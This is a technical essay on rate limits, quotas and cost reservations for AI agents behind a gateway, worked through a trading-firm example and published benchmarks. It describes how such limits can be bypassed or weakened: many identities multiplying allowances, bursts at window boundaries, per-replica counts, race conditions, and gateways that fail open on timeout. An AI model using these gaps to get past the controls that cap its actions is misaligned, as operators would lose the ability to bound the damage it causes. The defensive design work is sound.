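Even with a well-chosen key, a per-agent limit doesn't cap what a group of agents can do. Fernandez measured this under two settings, and the figures are easy to confuse.

The first test used 100, 500 and 1,000 identities, each requesting ten high-risk transfers. Every transfer scored 80, which was enough for ACP to refuse it. After three refusals, ACP temporarily blocked the identity from all actions. *N* identities could therefore make 3*N* attempts before all of them were blocked. In the discussion, Fernandez describes these attempts as actions an attacker could execute, but the results record every one as a refusal, so no money would have moved.

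The later test used one to five agents and transfers that scored 35, which is low enough for approval. Fernandez also lowered the thresholds so that repeated requests would raise the score sooner. Each agent got two transfers approved, had the third sent to a person, and had the fourth refused. A group of *N* agents therefore always got 2*N* transfers approved. This figure is smaller but more worrying, because these transfers would have gone through. The number approved per agent depends on the lowered thresholds.

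Fernandez presents the result as a safety property because coordinating gained the agents nothing beyond their separate allowances. This is reassuring only if something limits *N*. Under the same settings, an attacker with 1,000 identities could make 2,000 approved transfers.

As a remedy, Fernandez suggests adding up activity on a shared resource across all agents, although ACP leaves this to other software. A shared count could block legitimate actions at busy times, and it lets one agent's behaviour affect the others.

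### Four layers for the trading firm

The firm can count orders by several keys at once and allow an order only if it is within every limit. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes this rule in AgentCore. In its example, a group of users may make 100 requests a minute in total and each user may make 20. A user who has made 20 has to wait even if the group has capacity left, and everyone in the group has to wait once the group reaches 100.

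Suppose the trading firm has grown to several agents and three brokerage accounts. It could use four layers, with limits that are only illustrative here.

| Layer | Source of the counter key | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Verified certificate, or the template's name if agents share pods | 60 orders an hour |
| Originating task | Token signed by the scheduler | 20 orders in total |
| Account | The account in the order that goes to the broker | 100 orders an hour |
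| Whole fleet | The same fixed label for every order | 150 orders an hour |

If *a* agents work on *t* tasks and trade in *b* accounts, the number of orders in an hour can't exceed the smallest of 60*a*, 20*t*, 100*b* and 150. Different failures run into different limits:

- The trading agent starts five helpers to rebalance a portfolio, and all six begin placing needless orders. Their separate allowances add up to 360, but they share one task, so the gateway stops them at 20.
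- A fault in the scheduler starts the same task again every minute. Sixty tasks would allow 1,200 orders, but one agent handles them all and can place only 60.
- The trading agent and a hedging agent keep reacting to each other's trades, and each reaction starts a new task. Together the two agents could place 120 orders, but they trade in one account, which allows 100.
- A bad update makes every agent buy at once in all three accounts. The account limits would allow 300 orders, and the fleet limit stops them at 150.

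The fleet limit is the only one of the four that needs no identity. It still works if an agent obtains extra certificates or the scheduler issues too many tasks, as long as the orders pass through the gateway. The other three depend on correct labels, so the gateway should refuse any order with a missing or invalid label. AWS's gateway does the opposite by default and lets a request through if it can't work out a value it needs for a limit. AWS warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

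AgentCore checks rate limits before permissions, and AWS notes that a request counts toward the limit even if it is then refused permission. If agents share a limit, one that has no right to trade could block the firm's real orders by sending forbidden ones. AWS's remedy is to give such callers a limit of zero. A firm that builds its own gateway can check permissions first and count only the orders that pass.

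Faulty agents that do have permission can still use up a limit they share with other agents. Two of them could use 100 of the fleet's 150 orders in one account, leaving 50 for everyone else. Once those were used, no other agent could trade in that account until the limit allowed more orders. Lowering each agent's limit would make this less likely, but it would also stop a healthy agent sooner on a busy day.

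## Counting correctly across several servers

The trading firm's limit of 60 orders an hour per agent could apply to each clock hour or to any 60-minute period, and to the whole gateway or to each of its four replicas. If it applies to each clock hour and each replica, an agent could place 480 orders in two minutes without breaking the limit, with 240 just before the hour and 240 just after.

### Three ways to count

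The common methods are the fixed window, the sliding window (also called a rolling window) and the token bucket. In the table, *L* is the limit, *W* is the length of the window, *C* is the number of permits in a full bucket, and *r* is the number of permits the bucket gains per minute.

| Method | What the gateway stores | What it does on each request | Most actions that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
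| Fixed window | A count *n* and the number *k* of the current window | If ⌊now / *W*⌋ differs from *k*, update *k* and set *n* = 0. If *n* < *L*, allow and add 1 to *n* | 2*L* in a short time around a boundary |
| Sliding window | The time of each allowed action | Delete times older than now − *W*. If fewer than *L* remain, allow and store the current time | *L* in any period of length *W* |
| Token bucket | The permits left, *b*, and the time of the last update, *u* | Set *b* = min(*C*, *b* + *r* × (now − *u*)) and *u* = now. If *b* ≥ 1, allow and subtract 1 from *b* | *C* + *rt* in *t* minutes |

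A fixed window is the simplest way to count, but its count drops to zero at every boundary. With a limit of 60 orders an hour, an agent can place 60 at 9:59 and another 60 at 10:00, for a total of 120 in two minutes. The shared rate limit service in agentgateway's examples appears to have this weakness, since Jausovec (2026) explains in *Agentgateway rate limiting for agents* that an agent over its budget has to wait until the window resets.

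A sliding window has no boundary to exploit, but it needs more memory. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, counts 8 bytes for each stored timestamp, which comes to 800 MB for a million users with a limit of 100, compared with 16 MB for either of the other methods. The difference hardly matters for orders. An agent with a limit of 60 needs 480 bytes, so a thousand such agents would need a few megabytes at most, even with database overhead.

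A token bucket limits how quickly actions can pass. If it holds 5 permits and gains one a minute, at most 5 actions can pass at once and at most 5 + 20 = 25 in 20 minutes. A sliding window of 60 an hour would allow all 60 in the first minute.

In any hour, an agent can use the permits already in the bucket as well as those added during that hour. If the bucket holds 60 permits and gains 60 an hour, an agent that starts with a full bucket can place 120 orders in the first hour. To keep every hour at or below 60 orders, the capacity and the hourly refill must add up to at most 60, for example 5 and 55.

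Whether permits arrive gradually or all at once also matters. One sample configuration in agentgateway's documentation adds 5,000 permits at the end of each hour, so an agent can use 5,000 just before the refill and 5,000 just after it, as with a fixed window. Another limit in the same sample holds 60 permits and gains one per second, so after the first burst it allows only one request per second, although the documentation describes it as 60 requests per second.

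The firm could limit orders with both a sliding window, which gives an exact hourly cap, and a small token bucket, which prevents bursts. Both need a count that covers all four replicas.

### A separate limit in every replica

The quickest way to set up a limit is to let each replica count in its own memory. This needs no database and adds almost no delay, but it multiplies the limit by the number of replicas. If each of the four replicas has its own bucket of 5 permits that gains one a minute, an agent can place 100 orders in 20 minutes, instead of the 25 orders a single bucket would allow. If each has a fixed window of 60 orders an hour, the agent can place 4 × 120 = 480 orders between one minute before the hour and one minute after.

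Jausovec demonstrated the problem with two copies of agentgateway, each with a limit of 150 model tokens a minute. An agent that had used up its budget at the first copy got a full budget at the second, so it could use 300 tokens a minute in total. Ten copies would allow 1,500. *Local rate limiting*, from the documentation for another gateway, kgateway, describes the same effect with five copies that each allow 10 requests a second and together allow 50.

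If the operator has set the cluster to add replicas at busy times, the limit rises without anyone editing it, just when agents are most active. According to agentgateway's documentation, local counts also disappear when a replica restarts, which makes them unsuitable for limits over long periods such as a month.

The firm could divide the limit and give each replica 15 orders an hour. The total would then stay at 60 as long as there were four replicas and none restarted. But an agent that keeps one connection open may send all its orders to the same replica, which would stop it at 15.

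The operator should also check what the local limit counts. Envoy's *Local rate limit* describes a filter that takes one permit for each new connection, so an agent could open one connection and send any number of orders through it. Agentgateway's local limiter counts requests and can keep a separate bucket for each agent, but each rule holds at most 65,536 buckets. Past that, it drops the least used ones, and any agent that loses its bucket starts again with a full one.

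Local limits are still useful in front of a shared counter. kgateway recommends them because a flood of requests could otherwise overload the shared service. Envoy Gateway also offers both local and shared limits.

### Two replicas that read the same count

A shared counter keeps the replicas from multiplying the limit only if they update it correctly. Suppose an agent with a limit of 60 orders has placed 59, and two more orders reach different replicas at nearly the same time.

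| Step | Replica A | Replica B | Count in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 59 | | 59 |
| 2 | | Reads 59 | 59 |
| 3 | Allows its order and writes 60 | | 60 |
| 4 | | Allows its order and writes 60 | 60 |

The agent has now placed 61 orders, and the database shows 60. Guan describes the same fault in an example where two requests raise a counter from 31 to 32 instead of 33. The excess can be much larger than one. If an agent sends 20 orders in parallel and the replicas read the count for all of them before any replica writes, all 20 can pass.

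Most databases can add one to a number in a single step, so no addition gets lost. This common fix solves only one of the two problems here. The count would correctly show 61, but both orders would still pass because both replicas decided before adding. Each replica has to add first and then decide based on the result. One would get back 60 and allow its order, and the other would get 61 and refuse. This is enough for a fixed window.

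A sliding window takes several steps, and the database has to run them as one. Redis can do this with a script, a short program in the Lua language that runs inside the database. No other script can run until it finishes. For the firm's hourly limit, the script would do the following:

1. Delete the stored times that are more than an hour old.
2. Count the times that remain.
3. If there are fewer than 60, store the current time and return "allow".
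4. Otherwise, return "refuse".

Each stored time also needs a unique name, because the Redis structure in Guan's design keeps only one entry per name. If the time were used as the name, two orders in the same millisecond would count as one. Guan's version for simultaneous requests uses a random ID instead. Having the script read the time from Redis is also safer than taking it from the replicas, whose clocks may disagree.

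The firm has four layers of limits, so the script should add an order to all four counts only if the order is within every limit. If the gateway checked and updated the counts one at a time, an order that exceeded the fleet limit could already have used up some of the agent's allowance.

This is harder on Redis Cluster, a version of Redis that spreads its data over several machines, because a script can only cover counts that Redis stores together. Guan mentions hash tags, a naming rule that keeps chosen counts together. But every order also counts toward the fleet limit, so the firm would have to keep all of its counts together. One machine can easily handle the counts for no more than 150 orders an hour.

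Fernandez tested whether parallel requests could get past ACP's counter by having five workers each send the same transfer request four times. Of the 20 requests, ACP sent 3 to a person, refused 3 and blocked 14. The first six decisions matched those in a test that sent the requests one after another. A lock in the program's memory prevented the race, so the result applies only to a single copy of the program. For several copies, Fernandez requires a database that gives simultaneous transactions the same result as running them one at a time. Fernandez acknowledges that two checks can read the same count if the database offers a weaker guarantee.

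A limit on model tokens can't be this exact, because the gateway usually gets a call's token count from the response. In Jausovec's example, an agent with 100 tokens left makes a call that uses 150. The gateway returns the response and blocks the next call. An agent with ten calls in progress could exceed its limit by much more, since the gateway hasn't yet counted the tokens for any of them. Orders are easier to limit because the gateway can count each one before forwarding it.

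### When the counts disappear

The shared counter is itself a program that can fail, and how much the firm loses depends on the type of failure.

The worst case is a restart without saved data. The sample set-up in agentgateway's guide to tool-call limits runs Redis in a single pod with no permanent storage, which is fine for a demonstration. In production, if the pod failed, Kubernetes would start a new one with no counts, and an agent that had already placed 60 orders could place 60 more in the same hour. The operator might not notice, because the gateway would keep working. Saving the counts to disk prevents most of this loss.

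A standby copy of the database protects against the loss of a machine, but Redis Cluster confirms each write before the standby has received it. According to Guan, if the main copy fails in between, the standby takes over without the latest writes, which are permanently lost. If the main copy had counted 58 orders and the standby only 55, the agent could place three extra orders, far fewer than a full reset would allow.

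A network fault can also cut the main copy off from most of the cluster. The other machines then choose a new main copy, and for a time both the old and new copies may accept writes. Suppose the agent had placed 40 of its 60 allowed orders when the network split. If some gateway replicas could reach one copy and some the other, each copy could allow 20 more, for a total of 80. When the network recovered, the cluster would discard the old copy's changes, leaving a count of 60 orders placed instead of 80.

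Guan accepts these losses, arguing that losing a few counts is better than refusing all legitimate traffic, and adds that Databricks lets users briefly exceed their limits in exchange for faster responses. This approach is reasonable for most web traffic, and Guan is explicitly writing about requests that a client can delay or repeat. It is less convincing for orders, because the firm can't undo three extra purchases by correcting the count.

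The trading firm can use a stricter database because it places few orders. One option is PostgreSQL, a common database that can wait for a standby server to save each write before confirming it, and can make transactions behave as if they ran one at a time. Fernandez estimates that each PostgreSQL query takes 1–5 milliseconds, compared with 0.1–1 milliseconds for a trip to Redis. Waiting for the standby would add to the PostgreSQL time, but these delays would matter little to an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model.

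Whichever database it uses, the firm needs a rule for starting up with missing counts. The gateway could fetch the past hour's orders from the broker and rebuild the counts from them. If it can't do that, it could refuse orders for one full hour, after which the true count for the past hour is zero.

### Allowing or refusing orders during an outage

If the gateway can't reach the counter, it must either let actions through uncounted (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). The default varies by product.

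According to Envoy's *Rate limit*, if a call to the rate limit service fails, Envoy lets the request through and adds one to a statistic called failure_mode_allowed. It returns an error to the client only if the operator has turned on a setting called failure_mode_deny. The current reference, Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*, doesn't state the default for this setting, but documentation for an older version on pkg.go.dev, a site for software packages, gives it as false. An unset setting of this type is still false in the current version.

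Envoy also waits only 20 milliseconds by default for the rate limit service to answer, so a slow service has the same effect as a broken one. A looping agent might even cause this by sending enough requests to slow the service down. The operator should at least set an alert on failure_mode_allowed, since any increase means uncounted requests have gone through.

Agentgateway can use the same rate limit service, but it fails closed by default and waits 10 seconds. An operator who moves from one to the other would therefore get the opposite behaviour during an outage unless they set it explicitly. Agentgateway's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The main text gives failing closed, as does Jausovec, but a comment in a sample configuration on the same page gives failing open. The sample also sets the gateway to fail open, so anyone who copies it will get that behaviour.

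For the trading agent, reads and orders call for different choices:

- **Reads:** The gateway can usually fail open. An extra look at a share price does little harm, and an agent that can't see current prices may make worse decisions. The exception is a read that costs money or exposes private data.
- **Orders:** The gateway should fail closed. A missed purchase may lose the firm some profit, but a looping agent with no limit could keep buying for as long as the outage lasts.

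To get both, the operator can put the order tool on its own route, with its own rate limit policy.

Failing closed can also cause problems. The firm may need to sell a falling stock while the counter is down, so a person should be able to place orders by another route. If the counter runs in the same cluster that an agent repairs, the fault the agent needs to fix may also have stopped the counter, and the gateway would then refuse the repair. Running the counter elsewhere makes this less likely.

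As a compromise, Envoy can refuse a chosen percentage of requests during an outage, for example half. This makes little sense for orders, because an agent that keeps trying would succeed on half its attempts on average, with no cap on the total number of orders.

A local limit in each replica works better as a fallback. If each of the four replicas counts orders in its own memory and allows at most 15 an hour, the gateway can fail open and still pass no more than 60 an hour in total, provided no replica restarts. In normal operation, this limit would sometimes stop an agent whose orders all reach one replica, so the firm might prefer 30 per replica and accept up to 120 orders an hour in an outage.

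### What a record of past actions changes

The clearest published example of what counting adds is Fernandez's test with 500 transfers, in which the checker without a record of earlier requests approved every transfer. Its scoring code always got a count of zero for earlier requests, so each transfer kept its basic risk score of 35, which is low enough for approval.

The other checker added 15 points once it had recorded three matching requests within five minutes, and another 20 once it had recorded more than ten within a minute. After three refusals within ten minutes, it entered a cooldown and blocked everything.

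| Requests | Score | Decision | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Approved | 2 |
| 3–10 | 50 | Sent to a person | 8 |
| 11–13 | 70 | Refused | 3 |
| 14–500 | Not scored | Blocked in cooldown | 487 |

These numbers follow largely from the design of the test. They don't show that the rules would suit a real firm, because the test included no legitimate bursts of transfers that the checker should have allowed.

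Fernandez also gave every request the same timestamp, so no time passed during the test. Earlier requests never became too old to count, and the cooldown never ended. In practice, an agent that sent one transfer every three minutes would never have more than two in any five-minute period. Neither rule would apply, and all 500 transfers would probably go through in about 25 hours.

Even the figure of 2 approvals holds only because the test's checker recorded each request before scoring it, so the third request counted toward its own score. ACP's rules for implementers require scoring first, and in that order the third transfer would also have been approved without a person.

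Any policy engine that keeps no record of past requests would approve all 500 unless it received the history as input. Fernandez's conclusion omits this exception, but a later experiment by Fernandez shows it. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine of this kind, allowed ten identical transfers by itself. When Fernandez included the number of earlier requests in the input, OPA refused transfers once the number reached the threshold.

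Fernandez objects that another program then has to keep the count, and that OPA's decision and the update of the count don't happen in a single step. This is the same race that occurs between replicas, and a firm can avoid it the same way, by having the gateway add one to the count in Redis before giving OPA the result. Two simultaneous requests would get different numbers, so OPA couldn't approve both as the sixtieth order. A firm that already uses OPA can therefore keep it and still get a working limit.

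### The cost of keeping the counts

Fernandez found that ACP took less than a microsecond to check the rules for one decision when all the data was in the program's own memory. With ten workers running at once, ACP handled about 920,000 requests a second.

Fernandez then added a fixed delay to each storage call to imitate a database. Each request needs four storage calls. The last column below shows the most requests ten workers could handle if they did nothing but wait for storage.

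| Delay per call | Delay per request | Requests per second | Limit from waiting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 920,000 | None |
| 0.25 ms | 1 ms | 4,100 | 10,000 |
| 1 ms | 4 ms | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 5 ms | 20 ms | 470 | 500 |

The fall from 920,000 to 470 a second mostly reflects the choice of ten workers. A worker that waits 20 milliseconds for each request can handle at most 50 a second, so ten can handle 500. More workers would raise the total until the database became the bottleneck. Even 470 a second is about 1.7 million an hour, and the trading firm's fleet limit is 150.

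A test with a real Redis database gave similar results. ACP handled about 2,300 requests a second when it made seven or eight trips to Redis for each request, and about 4,200 when it grouped them into two trips. The same workload ran at about 376,000 requests a second in memory, although this figure varied widely between runs. Redis ran on the same computer as ACP, so ACP would probably be slower over a real network.

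The faster Redis version also seems to bring back the race condition. As Fernandez describes it, the first trip reads all the counts and the second writes the changes, so another request could read the old counts in between. The benchmark therefore measures how much shared storage slows requests, but not necessarily how much a correct shared limit would. A single script would prevent the race and need only one trip, so a correct version may not be any slower.

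Old entries can also slow a counter down. ACP's in-memory version handled about 80,000 requests a second when they came from 100 agents, but only about 12,000 when they all came from one, because each check searched the agent's whole history, which kept growing. The sliding-window script avoids this by deleting old times as it runs.

These tests used scripted requests, so they don't show how much a working agent would slow down. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured this slowdown for FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against a record of the messages and tool calls that may have influenced it. FORGE waits until its record includes all of those events before it decides. On a customer-service benchmark, the typical check took less than a millisecond, and the typical task took less than 7% longer.

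In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, where FORGE guarded against data theft, tasks took 35–104% longer. Part of the extra time came from the agent calling the model again after FORGE blocked an action. FORGE's policies mostly concern where data comes from and what the agent may do with it, so rate limits could add a different delay. But a refusal probably slows an agent down more than the check does, whatever the policy.

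For the trading firm, the main danger from slow storage is therefore a timeout. In Fernandez's slowest test, the four storage calls took 20 milliseconds. An Envoy gateway with default settings waits that long and then lets orders through uncounted, even if the database is still working.

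## Choosing limits from the loss you can accept

Once the gateway counts orders correctly, the trading firm has to decide how many to allow. It can start with the largest loss it would accept from a faulty agent and work back to the limits. This is better than using the numbers in a product's sample configuration, which aren't based on what the firm could lose.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose a fault makes every order from the trading agent a bad one. The loss depends on five quantities:

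- *L*, the most the firm can lose on one order
- *B*, the number of permits in a full token bucket
- *r*, the permits the bucket gains per minute
- *T*, the minutes from the first bad order until the gateway passes no more
- *m*, the orders already in flight when the fault begins

The bucket passes at most *B* + *rT* orders in *T* minutes, so the firm loses at most *L* × (*B* + *rT* + *m*).

Orders that the gateway passes during the *T* minutes are already part of *B* + *rT*, even if the broker executes them after the agent has stopped. Including them in *m* would count them twice, so *m* covers only orders that left the gateway before the *T* minutes began, and only if the fault spoils those too, as a corrupted price feed might.

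Suppose the firm caps each order at $2,000 and has no orders in flight.

| Burst | Refill per minute | Minutes until stopped | Most orders | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 25 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | $30,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 | $42,000 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | $30,000 |

Stopping the agent after ten minutes instead of twenty saves $20,000, while cutting the burst limit from 5 to 1 saves only $8,000. The burst limit matters most in the first few minutes. After that, nearly all of the loss comes from the refill rate and how long the agent runs.

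These figures assume the token bucket is the only limit. If all 25 orders in the first row belonged to one task, the limit of 20 orders per task would reduce the loss to $40,000.

The time is also the hardest quantity to predict. The 20-minute figure is right only if an alarm works and somebody who can stop the agent responds to it. If nobody notices until the market closes, the agent can place 395 orders and lose $790,000 over a full US trading session of 390 minutes.

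### When an order can lose more than its price

The bound holds only if *L* is the most that one order can lose. A share price can't fall below zero, so if the firm buys $2,000 of shares with its own money, it can lose at most $2,000 plus fees. The tool server still has to enforce the $2,000 maximum. A market order buys at whatever price is available, so the server should accept only limit orders, which state the highest price the firm will pay. It should reject any order for which that price times the number of shares exceeds $2,000.

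Losses on short sales have no such ceiling, because the share price can keep rising. The firm borrows shares, sells them for $2,000 and has to buy them back later. If the price triples, buying them back costs $6,000 and the firm loses $4,000.

Borrowed money causes a similar problem. With five times leverage, $2,000 of the firm's money controls a $10,000 position, so a 20% fall wipes out the $2,000 and a larger one may leave the firm in debt. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) describes how crypto futures exchanges charge periodic funding fees and take them from the money backing a position if the trader's wallet can't cover them. That can bring a forced sale closer even if the agent places no more orders.

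A firm that allows such trades should cap the size of its positions as well as the number of orders. Borjigin and colleagues show that if each dollar of exposure can lose at most *k* dollars in one time step, and a control keeps exposure at or below *E* dollars, the loss in that step is at most *kE* dollars. They call the result weak but robust. It covers only one step, and the firm has to choose a *k* high enough to hold even in a crash.

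The bound also depends on the controls from the earlier sections. Every order must pass through the gateway, all replicas must share one count, and the broker must execute each order only once.

### Why a rate limit needs a quota

A rate limit doesn't cap the total, so the bound keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. The trading firm could add a daily cap of *V* dollars on the combined value of all its agents' orders. For one agent, the bound reaches the cap when *T* is (*V*/*L* − *B* − *m*)/*r* minutes. With a cap of $100,000 and the settings in the first row of the table, that happens after 45 minutes. The cap makes no difference to a 20-minute incident, but it reduces the bound for a full session from $790,000 to $100,000.

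A shared daily cap takes effect sooner when several agents fail together. Three agents with their own buckets could place $150,000 of orders in 20 minutes, but they would reach a shared $100,000 cap in the twelfth minute. The cap also takes effect sooner late in the day, when healthy agents have already used part of it. If they have placed $60,000 of orders, a faulty agent can add only $40,000, but then the healthy agents can't trade until the next day either.

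Purchases and sales should both count toward the cap, because an agent that keeps buying and selling the same shares loses a little each time while its net purchases stay near zero. The total should reset to zero while the market is closed, because a fault that continues through a reset during trading could use up two days' allowance.

*The $1.6 Million Weekend*, by Derric Gilling in SD Times, is the usual example of what happens without a quota. *API Cost Protection*, a guide from the gateway vendor Zuplo, dates it to March 2026. In Gilling's account, a company's AI service reviews contracts for $1.58 each. An agent hits a timeout on a Friday evening and starts retrying, and by Monday morning the service has processed the same document a thousand times, with every request valid and within the rate limits. Gilling multiplies that cost by a batch of a thousand contracts to reach $1.6 million.

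This story is probably better read as a scenario than as a documented incident. Gilling doesn't name the company, and the Apidays newsletter *Community Spotlight* calls the story an example, although Zuplo lists it as an event from early 2026. Gilling is also an executive at WSO2 and runs its subsidiary Moesif, both of which sell tools for managing this kind of traffic.

For comparison, *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, each documented in a public bug report. The largest loss was about $2,150, and $1.6 million is more than 700 times that. A much larger loss is still possible, since companies rarely publish their worst bills in bug reports.

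The story's arithmetic is still useful. Gilling argues that "a slow retry loop passes every rate limit". A thousand retries over 63 hours is slow for one document, at about one every four minutes. But all thousand documents together need about 265 calls a minute, so a limit on the whole agent might have caught the loop. Even a limit of 100 calls a minute, though, would have allowed a bill of almost $600,000. One normal batch costs $1,580, so the company could have set a quota of $2,000 a day. That would have limited the weekend's bill to at most $8,000, since the weekend touches four calendar days.

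### Reserving the cost of a model call

Spending on model calls can exceed its cap in the same way that token use can exceed its limit, because the gateway can determine a call's cost only from the reply. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, accepts this restriction and concludes that such limits mainly protect against overspending across a series of calls rather than on one expensive call.

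The remedy is to reserve the money for a call before making it. The gateway works out the most the call could cost from the length of the input and the maximum length of the reply. If the budget is smaller than that amount, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise, it subtracts the amount from the budget, makes the call, and returns whatever the call didn't use when the reply arrives.

Khan compared this method with five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Each of the five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, and the version that reserved the cost first never did. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because three of the five controls count steps and were not designed to limit spending, and Khan had turned off the model's randomness, which made the runs nearly identical. There was also no overspending in a separate test of 160 runs, most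 of them with randomness on.

Khan's main proposal is a Rust budget type that prevents some coding mistakes. But a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimate did equally well for a single agent, so a firm can get most of the benefit in whatever language its gateway uses.

When several agents share a budget, checking it and subtracting from it have to happen in a single step, as with order counts. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call used 23. When each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded its usage afterwards, all three calls ran and used 69 units. When each agent had to reserve 31 units under a lock, only one could start, because two reservations would have totaled 62.

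That second result also shows a drawback of reserving budget. Two calls would actually have cost 46 units and fitted in the budget, but the gateway has to reserve enough for the worst case. Khan's default estimate reserved about six times the actual cost on average, and 2.5 times for the median call. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the estimate close to the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

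Amazon's model service, Bedrock, reserves tokens in production, although it does so to limit throughput rather than spending. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a request with a maximum reply of 32,000 tokens. AWS deducts 36,000 tokens from the customer's quota at the start, then lowers the deduction to 9,000 after a short reply. A customer who sets high maximums can therefore run out of quota while using little of it.

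A reservation can also be too small. If the customer lowers the maximum reply to 1,250 tokens, AWS deducts 5,250 at the start but still settles at 9,000, because for this model each output token counts five times in the final total but only once in the reservation. That may be acceptable for managing throughput, but a firm that wanted a hard spending cap would have to reserve at the full rate, here 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250 tokens.

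Models that reason before they answer can also exceed the bound. According to Khan, providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the maximum reply length may not limit, so the firm should also use the provider's setting for limiting reasoning.

Sometimes the gateway can't determine what a call used, for example because the connection failed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, sensibly returns the reservation only if it has confirmed that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reserved amount as used. It also keeps reservations in permanent storage so they survive a restart.

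Kubernetes gateways vary in how close they come to this. According to agentgateway's *Rate limiting for LLMs*, when agentgateway keeps a separate budget for each user or team, it deducts an estimate from the budget at the start and corrects it afterwards. Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota* describes an optional check that estimates the input at about one token per four characters of the request. The estimate leaves out the reply, so the remaining balance can go below zero. Traefik also counts a reply as zero tokens if it can't find the usage figure, so a change in the provider's response format could switch off the limit without any error.

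The trading firm can apply the same method to its daily value cap, with a better estimate because the maximum cost of a limit order to buy is known before the order leaves the tool server. The server can reserve that amount and release the unfilled part afterward. If the broker's response never arrives, the server should keep the full amount reserved until somebody finds out what happened to the order.

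### Setting limits from normal traffic

The loss a firm can accept determines how high the limits can be. If the firm will accept a loss of $40,000 on orders of $2,000 each, at most 20 orders can pass before someone stops the agent. If the burst is 5 orders and the response time is 20 minutes, the remaining 15 orders allow a refill rate of at most 0.75 orders a minute.

The firm then must check whether its agents can do their work under that ceiling. It can start by finding the busiest minute, hour and day in a log of past orders, and the most orders any one task needed. The log should include unusual but legitimate days, such as a market shock or the end of a quarter. Averages are of little use because an agent that averages ten orders an hour may send most of them within a few minutes. The firm should also check that the busiest periods weren't caused by faults.

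Next, the firm can run the proposed limit without enforcing it. Envoy AI Gateway's *Quota Policy* calls this shadow mode. The gateway updates its counters and records when a request would have exceeded the quota, but lets the request through. That product's quotas apply only to model tokens, so a firm that wanted a shadow mode for orders would have to build it into its own gateway or tool server. Shadow mode can't show how an agent will react to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. Some agents will wait, and others may retry at once or look for another way to complete the task.

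Suppose the firm sees in the log that a monthly rebalancing sends 15 orders spread over five minutes. A bucket with a burst of 5 and a refill of one a minute passes only 10 in that time. Raising the burst to 10 would let all 15 through, but it would also raise the possible loss in a 20-minute incident from $50,000 to $60,000, and that higher exposure would apply every day of the month. The firm could instead spread the rebalancing over ten minutes, which fits the existing limit and adds only a short delay. It could also halve the maximum order size, but that helps only if most orders are well below $2,000. Otherwise the agent will split its trades and need twice as many orders.

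There may be no setting that keeps the loss acceptable and still lets every good order through. In that case, if the firm can't spread out the work or shorten its response time, it has to refuse some good orders or accept a larger loss. The cost of a refused order is easy to overlook because it never appears on a statement, so the firm should at least record the price at each refusal and check later what the trade would have earned.

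AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends setting budgets for each round of the agent's loop, each task and each day, and checking them before each call rather than sending an alert afterwards. It also suggests slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget, and reserving hard cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. At the trading firm, slowing agents down may give someone time to notice before the cap stops every agent at once. AWS offers no measurements to support this advice.

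### A gate that shrinks orders

A gateway can shrink an order instead of passing it unchanged or refusing it. Borjigin and colleagues, most of whom work at a trading firm, built a gate that does this for crypto trading agents. In one of their examples, an agent asks for a position with five times leverage and half of its allotted funds. The gate removes the leverage, cuts the position to 20%, and makes the agent wait two minutes before its next trade. The limits tighten when prices are volatile, the account has been losing money, or the agent is using an add-on from an untrusted source.

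They tested several versions in a simulation based on three months of Bitcoin and Ether futures prices from late 2025, with forbidden orders mixed into the agent's normal ones.

| Gate | Largest fall in the account from its peak | Forbidden orders that got through | Legitimate orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limits, including a rate limit | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
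| Position limits that adjust to conditions | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| The same, with waiting times and an order-rate cap | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Full version | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

Limits on position size seem to have provided most of the protection. Adding waiting times and an order-rate cap barely changed the share of forbidden orders that got through, and the largest fall was slightly worse. This may reflect the simulation more than rate limits, because the simulation moved in 15-minute steps and the default waiting times were two minutes or less. An agent that sent dozens of orders a minute would be a better test.

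The reduction in losses is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulated strategy lost money on average with or without the gate, and anything that made it trade smaller amounts would have reduced the losses. The gate may still have affected legitimate trading despite the 0% in the last column, since an order that it shrank doesn't appear to count as blocked. Almost three quarters of the forbidden orders still got through the full version. Borjigin and colleagues explain that many of these were close to the boundary of what the rules allowed, and that they had tuned the gate to avoid blocking good orders.

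Even so, the simulation supports limiting the value at risk as well as the number of orders, because an agent can place one very large order without exceeding any rate limit.

### Limits that adapt to the load

Some rate limiters change their own limits, usually to keep a service fast. *Multi-Objective Adaptive Rate Limiting in Microservices Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained for services on Kubernetes. It learns by trial and error, and its score depends on the share of requests that succeed, how quickly the service responds, and how steady the limit stays. At each step it can raise or lower the limit by up to 50%.

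The system handled more requests than a fixed limit did and cut the slowest response times, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for both improvements. They are 23.7% and 31.4% in the abstract, and 30.9% and 38.2% in the conclusion.

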